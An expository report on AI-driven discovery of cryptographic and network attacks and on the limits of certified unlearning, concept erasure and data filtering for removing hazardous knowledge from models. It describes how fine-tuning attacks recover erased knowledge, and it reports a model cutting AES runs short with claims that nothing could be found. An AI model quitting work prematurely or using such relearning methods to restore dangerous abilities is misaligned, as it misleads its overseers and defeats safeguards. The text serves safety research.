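In July 2026, Anthropic described an attack that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. A team of AI agents found the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. It halves the scheme's effective key size. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. The person overseeing the agents was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Nobody had deployed HAWK,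 so the attack put no users at risk.

Before July, a developer who wanted to delete this attack from the training data would have had nothing to put in the forget set. The same is true of the coin biases that models inferred from individual flips. The developer could have returned the original model unchanged with a perfect certificate, and the model would still have been able to find the attack.

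Deleting the research that the attack built on might have worked better. Mathematicians had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry would make an attack possible, but they had not established whether HAWK had one that an attacker could find. The agents found one after reviewing the literature extensively. Without that literature, they might have taken longer, though nobody has tested this. But the developer would have had to choose which papers to delete before anyone knew that they led to an attack. The agents could also read published papers as they worked, so deleting papers from the training data alone might have made little difference.

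Anthropic also reported an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used block cipher, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. The attack is 200 to 800 times as fast as the previous best, but still completely impractical. Existing knowledge may have slowed the discovery. The system ended early runs with messages saying there was nothing easy to find in "the most-studied block cipher in existence", and a researcher had to keep telling it to look for new ideas.

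On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't judge how much the models relied on published work or on guidance from researchers. Still, because both companies made such discoveries, the ability is less likely to come from a peculiarity of one company's training data.

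The companies responded by restricting access to the findings, tightening security around their most capable models and strengthening the safeguards that stop models from helping to develop new attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention removing anything from training data. It is hard to see what they would have removed, because designing better cryptography requires the same mathematics.

### An unplanned route into a network

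The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published evidence from computer security in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network built to test how well AI models can break into computer systems. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find, so there was no intended solution that a training document could have given away.

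The models started with a network connection but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

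AISI's technical report, which Zorz (2026) quotes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes how the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier tests. The models drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography, most of which people need to build or maintain computers. Deleting published descriptions of past attacks might have made the task harder, but AISI didn't test models trained without them.

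The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a standard Windows protection was disabled. Zorz also reports that a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. These are good reasons not to use this test to predict how a well-defended company would fare. They matter less to the source premise, because AISI hadn't planned the router mistake either and the models had to discover it themselves.

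Discovery is also central to how OpenAI defines "Critical", a level of cyber capability above the "High" rating it gave GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can reach it by building working *zero-day exploits*, attacks on flaws that defenders don't know about, in many hardened real-world systems without human help. It can also qualify by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. A forget set can include every public description of a known flaw, but a zero-day flaw has no public description to delete. Constantin reports that AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet this threshold.

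Attackers don't yet seem to depend on such discoveries. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026 but noted that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The attackers combined cheap open models, or illegally resold access to other models, with software made for authorized security testing.

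Documents about the weaknesses these attacks exploit do exist, and a model trained without those documents might be a worse hacker. But the attackers' software already provides tools for finding and exploiting known weaknesses, so it could probably make up for some of what the model hadn't learned.

### Why laboratory work may be different

A model can make up for a missing document by guessing if it can test its guesses cheaply. If each guess works with probability *p* and costs *c* to check, and the guesses are independent, the expected cost of finding one that works is

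$$\frac{c}{p}$$

Suppose one guess in 10,000 works, while someone who has the right document succeeds half the time.

| | Cost of one check | Expected cost without the document | Expected cost with the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a program | $0.01 | $100 | $0.02 |
| Week-long laboratory experiment | $1,000 | $10 million | $2,000 |

Deleting the document adds about $100 to the cost of the computational task and almost $10 million to that of the laboratory task. Running the laboratory experiments one after another would also take 192 years. These numbers are invented, and a good experimenter would learn from failures and need fewer attempts. But they show why the same deletion could be nearly useless in one field and valuable in another.

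The HAWK attack was easy to check because the agents could run it on a small version of the scheme and see whether it recovered the key. Some mathematical work is harder to check. Nobody can run the attack on weakened AES, for example, because it needs the encryption of 2<sup>105</sup> chosen messages. Mythos Preview found the method in about a week, but two researchers at Anthropic needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

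Checking can also be difficult in cybersecurity. An attacker can often copy a piece of software and experiment on it in private, where failures don't matter, but a failed attempt on a live network may alert the defenders and end the attack. The models in AISI's test could fail repeatedly because no defenders were watching.

Biological work usually needs physical experiments. A computer can predict the likely shape of a protein, but it can't establish that a protocol will work in a particular laboratory. Success may depend on an exact concentration, how long a sample sat at room temperature or the skill of the person handling it. A model that never learned such details may have no easy way to work them out.

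This contrast between biology and computer security is inferred from the cost of checking results, because none of the filtering experiments compared how well a filtered model could make new discoveries in the two fields. Someone with a laboratory could also run an experiment, paste the results into the prompt and ask what to change. The model would then have data that was in no training document, though the user would still have to pay for each experiment and carry it out competently. Laboratory automation could reduce both the expense and the skill required.

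Defenders also have different options in cryptography and biology. When a model finds a flaw in a cipher, its users can switch to another cipher, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027. When a model finds a new biological hazard, defenders need vaccines or treatments, which take time to develop. Deleting documents may therefore be more useful against biological hazards, even if it only delays an attacker.

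## Certified removal of features, labels, classes and concepts

All the certificates described so far apply to a list of documents, so the developer has to work out which documents belong on it. A certificate covering everything that teaches a model to make a compound would avoid that step. Researchers have proved guarantees for several targets broader than a list: single values in the data, whole categories, domains of text and abstract concepts.

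### Features and labels

Suppose thousands of social media posts repeat a celebrity's leaked home address. Deleting the posts would remove the address along with everything else in them. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that instead corrects only the affected values, which can be *features*, which a model takes as input, or *labels*, the answers it learns to give.

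Let *Z* be the affected examples and *Z̃* their corrected versions. The method starts from the trained weights *w\** and makes one correction:

$$w^{-} = w^{*} - H^{-1}\Big(\sum_{\tilde z \in \tilde Z} \nabla \ell(\tilde z) - \sum_{z \in Z} \nabla \ell(z)\Big)$$

This is the same Newton update, but it adds the influence of the corrected examples as well as subtracting that of the old ones. The earlier model has one weight and predicts that value for every case. Trained on 2, 4 and 9, it predicts their mean, 5. If the 9 should have been a 6, the gradient at a weight of 5 changes from 2 × (5 − 9) = −8 to 2 × (5 − 6) = −2 for that example, which raises the total gradient by 6. The three examples have a total curvature of 6, so the new weight is 5 − 6/6 = 4, the mean of 2, 4 and 6.

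A developer can also remove a column of the data, such as one that records whether an email contains a particular person's name. The developer sets every value in the column to zero, updates the model and then drops that input. Warnecke and colleagues prove that training with the zeroed column gives the same model as training without the column, if the model multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results.

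The reference here is a model trained from scratch on the corrected dataset. The certificate has the same form as certified removal, with the corrected data in place of the retain set. The proof requires a strongly convex loss, such as that of regularized logistic regression. When the correction changes features, the gradient left over after the update has a length of at most

$$\frac{\gamma_z^2\,\gamma''}{\lambda^2}\,M^2\,|Z|^2$$

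where *M* limits the total change to the features of each example, |*Z*| is the number of affected examples, and the other symbols describe the smoothness of the loss and the strength of the regularization. Correcting twice as many examples makes the bound four times as large. As in Guo and colleagues' method, noise added during training hides what is left.

There is no such guarantee for neural networks, but Warnecke and colleagues still applied their update to a recurrent language model with 3.3 million parameters. The update took less than 30 seconds. They had to correct both the features and the labels, because each word in a language model is first a label to predict and then a feature used to predict the next word.

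Even a perfect correction for a deleted column does not remove related information in other columns. For example, a hiring model trained without a gender column can still infer gender from first names.

### Classes

To remove a class from an image classifier, a developer puts every example of that class in the forget set. The reference is a classifier trained only on the other classes, and the ordinary certificate applies. Dolgova and Stich, for example, used noisy fine-tuning to certify the deletion of one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. A classifier retrained without cats never outputs "cat", so its accuracy on cats is 0%.

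The model may still represent cats internally. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* by training a *linear probe*, a linear classifier, on the features in the network's last layer. The probe's training data included labeled examples of the removed classes. The table gives the probe's accuracy on those classes.

| Dataset and number of classes removed | Features from the original model | Features from the retrained model |
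|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 of 10 | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 3 of 10 | 94.0% | 67.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 1 of 100 | 75.0% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 of 100 | 75.9% | 60.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1 of 200 | 60.8% | 46.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 of 200 | 66.1% | 30.4% |

The retrained models had never seen the removed classes, but they had presumably learned to detect fur, ears and outlines from other animals. Those features also help to separate cats from dogs, so the probe only had to map them to labels. In each dataset, accuracy was lower when more classes were missing, as expected if the remaining classes supply the useful features. The retrained model did better than the original on one class of CIFAR-100, but that class is small and the result may be partly chance.

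Gao and colleagues treat high probe accuracy as a sign of failed unlearning. In their tests on CIFAR-10, training the model on random labels for the forgotten images left a probe accuracy of 92.5%, compared with 77.4% for the retrained model, so this method left extra information behind. Two other methods had probe accuracies of 67.1% and 61.8%, below the retrained model, so they removed more than deleting the data would have. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) argues for measuring the gap from the retrained model, because visual representations naturally encode class structure. This is the right comparison for judging deletion, but for a safety team that wants to stop anyone from easily recovering the class, even the retrained model's 77.4% is a problem.

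A model can match the retrained model's outputs and still have different internal features. For example, doubling every feature in the last layer and halving the weights applied to them leaves all the outputs unchanged. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, prove that such a mismatch is possible and also found it in practice. They trained ten reference models without one class and compared their features with those of other models, on a scale where 1 means identical geometry. On images from the forgotten class, another retrained model scored 0.80 on average, while a model treated with SCRUB, a popular unlearning method, scored 0.52. Both models had 0% accuracy on the forgotten class and about 99% on the others.

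Certified removal covers internal features as well as outputs, so a tightly certified model should be about as easy to probe for cats as one retrained without the deleted data.

### Domains of data

A domain such as toxic language has no fixed list of members. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, treat it as a probability distribution from which the unwanted examples came. Let $p_1$ be the unwanted distribution, $p_2$ the one to keep and $p$ the distribution of the data after some deletions. *Distributional unlearning* requires

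$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p) \ge \rho \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{KL}(p_2 \,\|\, p) \le \beta$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures, in units called nats, how much worse the second distribution predicts samples from the first than the first does itself. The edited data must predict the unwanted domain poorly but predict well the domain the developer wants to keep. The paper uses the name epsilon for β, but this quantity is unrelated to the epsilon of a deletion certificate.

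This definition doesn't use a retrained reference. It limits the data, and the limits then carry over to models trained on them. For bell curves with the same spread, the best achievable combinations are

$$\beta = \big(\sqrt{\rho} - \sqrt{K}\big)^2, \qquad \rho \ge K$$

where *K* is the divergence of the unwanted domain from the retained one. If *K* is 2, keeping only the retained data gives a removal of 2 at no cost. If the developer accepts a β of 0.1, the removal can rise to 3. The edited data are then further from the unwanted domain than the retained data are, so this standard can demand more than retraining on the retain set.

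The main result concerns a model *h* that predicts as well as possible on the edited data. Compared with the best predictor for the unwanted domain, $h_1$, its loss there is higher by at least

$$L(h; p_1) - L(h_1; p_1) \ge \rho - \delta_1$$

where $\delta_1$ is the divergence between the inputs alone. The subtraction matters a great deal for rare hazards. In the running example, 100 of the million documents state the recipe. If they look like nothing else in the corpus, their divergence from the full dataset is the natural logarithm of 10,000, or 9.2 nats, before the developer has deleted anything. Deleting 90 of them raises it to 11.5. But if only recipe documents ask how to make the compound, the questions alone diverge by just as much. The guaranteed rise in loss is then zero in both cases, as it should be, since the model can still learn the recipe from the documents that remain.

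Allouah and colleagues rank the unwanted samples and delete them in that order. The simplest version ranks them by distance from the average of the retained data and deletes the most distant first. The table shows what share of the unwanted samples they had to delete to halve a measure of the domain's influence. For the bell curves, the target was instead half the removal that full deletion would achieve.

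| Unwanted domain | Random deletion | Selective deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve close to the retained one | 65% | 18% |
| Bell curve far from the retained one | 65% | 50% |
| Profane comments | 100% | 85% |
| Spam text messages | 90% | 75% |
| Cat photographs | 80% | 50% |

These savings don't carry over when the goal is to remove a capability entirely, because a classifier that recognizes half as many cats still recognizes many. The ranking also seems badly suited to recipes, since it would delete the most distinctive ones first and leave those that resemble ordinary chemistry, which a model could still learn from.

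*Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (Pandey and Kulkarni, 2026) replaces the divergence with a test of how easily an observer can tell which of two distributions a sample came from. Telling the edited data from the unwanted domain must be at least as easy as telling apart two reference distributions that the developer chooses. Telling the edited data from the retained data must be at least as hard as telling apart a second pair that the developer chooses. The second condition guarantees that *every* bounded score has a similar average on the edited and retained data, but the first guarantees only that *some* bounded score has a clearly different average on the edited data and the unwanted domain. Pandey and Kulkarni describe this as a guarantee of increased loss on the unwanted domain, but the score that differs need not measure the ability that worries the developer.

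Both papers also assume that someone has already identified samples of the unwanted domain. The guarantee covers a distribution, but the developer still needs a way to tell which documents belong to it.

### Concepts inside a model

*Concept erasure* edits the vectors of numbers that a model computes while processing an input. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, give an exact guarantee for the case where the reader of those vectors is linear. Let *x* be the vector and let *c* be 1 if the input has the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The concept is *linearly guarded* if no linear predictor of *c* from *x* has a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss. They prove that this holds exactly when the two groups have the same average vector, or equivalently when

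$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, c) = 0 \quad \text{for every component } i$$

With a convex loss, replacing every vector with the average of its group never makes a linear predictor do worse. If all the groups have the same average, every vector becomes the same point, so a linear predictor can do no better than a constant prediction.

To reach this condition with the smallest possible edit, LEACE uses

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[x])$$

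*W* rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, *P* picks out the directions that correlate with the concept, and *W*<sup>+</sup> undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes the correlation. For a yes-or-no concept, this removes at most one direction. The guarantee limits what a certain kind of predictor can find, whatever data the model trained on, and does not compare the model with a retrained one.

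Suppose a model represents each passage with two numbers, and these four passages are equally common:

| First number | Second number | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Hazardous |
| −1 | −1 | Hazardous |
| 1 | −1 | Harmless |
| −1 | 1 | Harmless |

Both groups average (0, 0), so the concept is linearly guarded and LEACE would change nothing. A linear reader that outputs probabilities can do no better than predicting 50% every time. But a nonlinear reader can tell the groups apart by multiplying the two numbers, since the product is 1 for every hazardous passage and −1 for every harmless one.

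A linear reader can still classify these passages more accurately than a constant guess. A rule that calls a passage hazardous when its two numbers add up to more than 1 is right for three of the four passages, while a constant guess is right for two. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it covers only convex losses, and accuracy isn't one. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about scores that rank examples. It also distinguishes guarding a concept overall from guarding it within each group of a task. For example, if the second number in the table marks the subject, with 1 for biology and −1 for chemistry, a linear reader applied only to biology passages can identify the hazardous ones perfectly from the first number.

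Later layers of a neural network process the output of earlier ones nonlinearly, so Belrose and colleagues apply the edit at every layer, a method they call concept scrubbing. When they used it to erase parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the language model LLaMA 7B, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing an equally large random part of the representation left the error at 0.69, so the model evidently relied on part-of-speech information. They did not test narrower concepts, and they warn that a model trained with this erasure in place might learn to encode the concept nonlinearly.

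One conjecture is that it isn't feasible to prevent every nonlinear model from recovering a concept from a representation without damaging the representation, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. In the worst case, the representation could contain the concept in encrypted form, and an editor who couldn't find it couldn't remove it without damaging other information.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) examines how much information can remain after a concept is erased so completely that nothing can recover it from the output. Suppose there are four equally likely representations, two for each group. Identifying one takes 2 bits, 1 of which identifies its group. Perfect erasure of the group can keep at most the other bit. To keep that bit, it pairs each representation in one group with one in the other and gives both the same output.

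This pairing reaches the limit when the two groups' probabilities match after reordering. If they don't, perfect erasure is still possible, but the paper's method loses more useful information. The method also assumes a finite list of representations, each belonging to only one group. It needs their probabilities, which developers would have to estimate from samples. Replacing every representation with random noise would avoid these requirements, but it would make the model useless.

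### When the concept is a hazard

Knowledge useful for making a weapon has no natural label, agreed boundary or column of its own in a dataset, and much of it is also useful for making medicines. The table shows what each guarantee requires and how much of that guarantee still holds for this kind of knowledge.

| Guarantee | What the developer must supply | What survives for hazardous knowledge |
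|---|---|---|
| Correcting features or labels | The exact values to change | A certificate for specific details, such as one temperature, if the loss is strongly convex |
| Removing a class | A label for every example | A match with a model retrained without the labeled examples |
| Distributional unlearning | Samples of the unwanted and permitted domains | A limit on averages, which weakens as the domains overlap |
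| Linear concept erasure | A label for each representation | Protection against linear readers of that label |
| Perfect concept erasure | The probabilities of all representations in each group | The limit on what can remain, but not the pairing method if groups share representations |

Distributional unlearning has a worse trade-off when the two domains overlap more. With a tolerated damage of 0.1, bell curves with a *K* of 2 allow a removal of 3, but curves that overlap more, with a *K* of 0.1, allow only 0.4. If the two domains were identical, every unit of removal would do one unit of damage. The experiment with profane comments showed a similar effect. Deleting all of them made a classifier worse at detecting toxicity in the *other* comments, because the profane ones had helped it learn to detect toxicity in general.

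Overlap also breaks the pairing method for perfect erasure. A passage on purifying a chemical can help someone make either a drug or a weapon, so it belongs to both groups. The developer has to assign it to one of them, and the mathematics doesn't determine which.

None of the proofs cover the choice of which data to label hazardous. One developer might label only the 100 recipe documents, while another also includes the 900 chemistry texts. Both could obtain valid certificates for models with very different abilities.

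If labelers mark passages wrongly at random, less than half the time, the covariance between the representation and the noisy label is a scaled-down version of its covariance with the true label. Given enough data, setting it to zero still prevents linear classifiers from detecting the true concept. This is an advantage over deleting documents, where every missed copy stays in the training data. But the advantage disappears if the mistakes follow a pattern, as when labelers miss most recipes that don't name the compound.

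Using concept erasure to remove the label "hazardous" makes it harder to tell from a model's representations whether a passage is dangerous, but the passage's contents may remain. A model can state a temperature without representing that the temperature belongs to a weapon. Scrubbing parts of speech damaged LLaMA's predictions because the model uses grammar to predict words, but it may not rely on the label "hazardous" in the same way when it writes out a recipe. Erasing the label might even make a model less safe, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests has to distinguish them from harmless ones.

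To remove the recipe's contents, a developer would have to erase the facts and skills the recipe depends on. Each would need its own labels, and the skills would also be useful in ordinary chemistry. The edit would also be fragile in an open-weight model. Allouah and colleagues note that changes to internal representations are potentially reversible. A user who runs the model could also leave out the erasing step.

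## Whether zero information in the model means the knowledge is gone

Concept erasure limits what certain probes can find inside a model. A developer could try to prove the stronger claim that the model contains no information about the hazard. Information theory defines this claim exactly, but a model that satisfies it can still relearn the hazardous knowledge almost immediately.

### Information about documents and information about answers

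*Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The uncertainty about an answer *Y* is its entropy, $H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, and the mutual information between *Y* and some observation *Z* is

$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)$$

where *H*(*Y* | *Z*) is the average uncertainty that remains after someone has seen *Z*. If four answers are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. An observation that always rules out two of them leaves 1 bit, so the mutual information is 1 bit. It is zero exactly when *Y* and *Z* are independent.

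The claim that a model contains no information about a hazard can mean that either of two quantities is zero. *Document information* is the mutual information between the hazardous documents and the model's weights. *Answer information* is the mutual information between the right answers to a set of questions and the model's internal representations, the vectors it computes when it processes those questions.

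In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) treat the hazardous documents as a random draw, independent of the rest of the corpus. Filtering out all of them then leaves the model with zero information about them. But the model may still be able to do the hazardous task, because it can learn the task from harmless documents.

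Real documents overlap, which complicates the definition. In the running example, even a perfectly retrained model's weights reveal what the 40 deleted documents said, because the model was trained on the 60 remaining paraphrases. Retraining removes only the information about the forget set *beyond what the retain set already reveals*. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) bases an unlearning method on a similar idea, counting only what the forget set adds to the rest of the data.

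### Why zero is stronger than a failed test

A decoder is any program that reads the representation and predicts the answer. If the representation contains no information about the answer, no decoder can beat guessing from base rates. A poor test score shows only that one decoder, the model's own output layer, fails.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, trained new decoders on the internal layers of models that had supposedly forgotten some news articles. When asked what year Paul O'Grady had hosted Elton John's stag party, models treated with three unlearning methods answered 2004, 2001 and 2000. Decoders attached to an earlier layer produced the correct year, 2005, for all three.

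They also prove that this gap can be arbitrarily large. A language model gives each possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give 67%, 24% and 9%, and so do scores of 7, 6 and 5, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. If unlearning adjusts the output layer so that a piece of knowledge raises all the scores equally, the knowledge no longer affects the output but stays in the representation.

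Even a little information about an answer can still help a decoder guess it. For a yes-or-no question with even odds, Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, limits any decoder to 68% accuracy if the representation holds 0.1 bits about the answer, and to 56% if it holds 0.01 bits. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) cites a looser form of the inequality that sets no limit for yes-or-no questions. Its experiments are more informative, because they found that after every major unlearning method tested, a linear decoder could still tell from the representations which examples the model was supposed to have forgotten.

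Under the proposed audit, a near-zero reading of the information that survives unlearning could serve as a certificate of deletion. But testing decoders can only establish a minimum for that information. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) explain in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a decoder's success proves the information is there, while its failure may only mean that a better decoder exists. The audit's estimator also gives a lower bound, so a high reading proves that unlearning was incomplete, but a low one doesn't prove that it succeeded.

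### Why an untrained network also contains the answers

A working language model can hardly reach zero information about the answer. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a standard language model almost surely gives different prompts different final representations. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models, and built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the representations.

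The model's representation identifies the question. If each question has one right answer, a decoder with every answer built in can recover that answer from the representation. Mutual information allows such decoders, so the information about the answer is as high as it can be, even in an untrained network with random weights. To reach zero, a model would have to stop distinguishing the questions. *Representation Unlearning* (2026) tries to move toward this by pushing the representations of forgotten examples toward the average of the whole dataset, though it minimizes an approximation because the exact quantity is intractable.

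Subtracting the information already in the question would give every model a score of zero, including one that can recite the recipe. The model computes its representation from the question, so the representation can't add any information about the answer. Mutual information doesn't measure the computation needed to get from the question to the answer, and users want a model to do that computation for them.

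### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, count only what a limited reader can extract. Let 𝒱 be the set of prediction methods available to the reader. The *usable information* is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid Z)$$

where $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid Z)$ is the lowest average prediction error, measured in bits, that any method in 𝒱 achieves after seeing *Z*, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the lowest without it. If 𝒱 contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear ones, a zero is the kind of protection that linear concept erasure provides.

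Xu and colleagues give the example of coded messages intercepted from an enemy. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation could break the code, but almost no usable information for someone who can't break it. Decrypting them creates usable information, whereas no amount of processing can increase mutual information.

If a model held a recipe in encrypted form, the recipe would count as present under mutual information, but its usable information would be close to zero for a reader without the key and high for a reader with it. Usable information seems closer to what a safety team needs, but the team has to specify which readers it means, and the result doesn't cover anyone with better methods than theirs.

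Usable information is also easier to measure than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that a sample gives a reliable estimate if 𝒱 isn't too complex. Estimates of mutual information are much less reliable for long vectors. One popular estimator can't give a value above 6 bits from a batch of 64 examples, however much information there is.

The measurement still needs a baseline. Rosati and colleagues trained a small language model, BERT-Tiny, to distinguish two kinds of news story and then tried to remove that ability. A simple decoder extracted 0.66 bits of information before the removal and 0.17 bits after it. It extracted 0.20 bits from an untrained network, presumably because even random processing preserves the words of a story. *Conditional probing* (2021) proposes correcting for this by giving the decoder the baseline too and counting only what the representation adds.

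In the same experiment, these readings predicted relearning poorly. The scrubbed model regained the ability after 252 training updates on average. The untrained network had a slightly higher reading but hadn't learned the task after 1,000 updates.

### One function, many learning speeds

Rosati and colleagues ask whether the amount of information in a model at release can guarantee slow recovery. They measure *recovery time*, the number of training updates an attacker needs to bring the model's error on the hazardous task below a chosen level. An information-based certificate would use the amount of information in the model to calculate the minimum number of updates that any attack in a specified class would need.

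Their argument begins with the fact that different weights can compute the same function. Suppose one model multiplies its input by a weight *w*, and a second model stores *v* = *w*/10 and multiplies the input by 10*v*. The outputs are identical, but the gradient for *v* is 10 times as large as the gradient for *w*, and any change in *v* is multiplied by 10 in the output. The same training step therefore changes the second model's behavior 100 times as much.

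Rewriting a model in a reversible way like this leaves its mutual information unchanged. The certificate must then give every version the same number, and that number must be true of all of them, including the one that learns fastest:

$$B(\text{information}) \le \min_{\text{versions}} \text{recovery time}$$

*B* is the minimum number of updates the certificate guarantees recovery will take. In one run, Rosati and colleagues rewrote the scrubbed BERT-Tiny model without changing its outputs or representations, and recovery then took 25 updates instead of 280. No certificate based only on information could have guaranteed a *B* above 25 for either version.

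This limit doesn't rule out a useful certificate, because all the versions might be slow to recover. Some differences between versions also disappear when the attacker adapts. In another experiment, the researchers built 14 versions of a news classifier whose representation was constant, so it held no information about the answer. The fastest version typically recovered in one update, while others failed to recover in 500. But an attacker who adjusted the size of the training steps could have made every version recover as quickly as the fastest, except one whose gradient was exactly zero.

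### Two worked examples

Rosati and colleagues use a model made of a single number, which is also its prediction, to show that information can stay fixed while recovery time changes. Say the number starts at 0 and each training step moves it halfway to the current example's label. One hazardous example is labeled +1 or −1 with equal probability, and nine harmless examples are labeled 0.

If the hazardous example comes last, the model ends at +0.5 or −0.5. If it comes first, the nine harmless steps each halve the number, and it ends at about +0.001 or −0.001. In both cases the sign reveals the hazardous label, so the document information is 1 bit. An attacker then trains on the hazardous example again, closing a tenth of the remaining gap with each update, until the prediction is within 0.2 of the label.

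| Hazardous example | Document information | Model at release | Updates to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comes last | 1 bit | ±0.5 | 9 |
| Comes first | 1 bit | About ±0.001 | 16 |
| Left out | 0 bits | 0 | 16 |

The two training orders leave the same information in the model but lead to different recovery times. If the hazardous example comes first, the model takes as long to recover as one that never trained on it. This illustration depends on perfect precision, since a real computer would round the number to 0 after enough harmless steps and lose the sign. In a test on a 160-million-parameter language model, recovery also tended to be quicker when the target material came later in training, though Rosati and colleagues didn't measure the information in those models.

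Their other construction has neither kind of information. The input *X* is +1 or −1, and the right answer is *X*. The model's representation is *aX*, and the weight *a* is 0 at release, so the representation is always 0 and contains no information about the answer. The developer trained only a separate weight, on harmless data, so the weights contain no information about the hazardous examples.

The error on any hazardous example is ½(*a* − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at *a* = 0. One update with a step size of 1 moves *a* to 1, and the model is then always right. A certificate that relies only on zero information therefore can't guarantee that relearning takes more than one update. A model with the representation *abX* also has zero answer information when both weights are 0, but its gradient is zero too, so the same attack never changes it.

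Recovery is fast because the input already contains the answer, and the model lacks only the connection between the two. That connection resembles a general skill more than an arbitrary detail, such as a decomposition temperature, which the attacker would have to get from another source. Rosati and colleagues' theorem doesn't remove the need for that source, because it concerns how fast a model learns from hazardous data that the attacker already has.

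### A second look at the filtered models

Rosati and colleagues also reexamined the models from O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance*, which found that filtering out biothreat documents made hazardous knowledge slow to restore. They trained the filtered and unfiltered models on WMDP biology questions, using both the released versions and versions rewritten in ways that didn't change their outputs.

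As released, the unfiltered model learned the training questions faster than the filtered one. After the researchers rewrote the filtered model, it learned them about as quickly as the unfiltered one. When they instead rewrote the unfiltered model, it learned more slowly than the original filtered model. Rewriting could therefore eliminate or reverse filtering's apparent advantage in slowing recovery, even though the developer had removed no additional data.

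In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues call the original resistance "simply artifacts" of how the weights happened to represent the model. That claim is stronger than their experiment supports. They used three runs per condition, 293 updates and one benchmark, with 100 questions held back for testing. On those questions, the rewritten filtered model still ended with a somewhat lower score than the unfiltered one. They also kept the training method fixed, so the results don't show how the models would compare if an attacker tuned the method to each. O'Brien and colleagues' own attack was far longer and used scientific papers. Later in the paper, Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to "these runs and budget", which is better supported.

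O'Brien and colleagues don't appear to have replied by early December 2026. They last revised their paper in February, before the reanalysis. In their model card for *deep ignorance unfiltered*, they had invited others to test whether filtering resists tampering less than their experiments suggested.

### Measuring recovery directly

Glarou and Jaggi, who suppressed medical knowledge during training, also found that a model can perform far worse on medical text without being harder to retrain. Training programs keep running averages of past adjustments. When ordinary training and suppression shared these averages, a model with 113 million parameters had a loss on medical papers 13.83 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.75 when the averages were separate. But the model with the higher loss recovered with slightly less retraining, 1.79 times what a filtered model needed instead of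 1.93 times. Nearly all of its extra loss disappeared within the first few updates.

Recovery cost can also be measured in money. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues filtered viral proteins out of the training data for models that learn patterns in protein sequences. This reduced performance on viral proteins, particularly in larger models. Further training on the removed protein families restored it and cost about $80 in computing, even for the largest models. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) still lists strict filtering among the most promising safeguards for open models, because undoing it often takes much more computation than undoing protections added after training.

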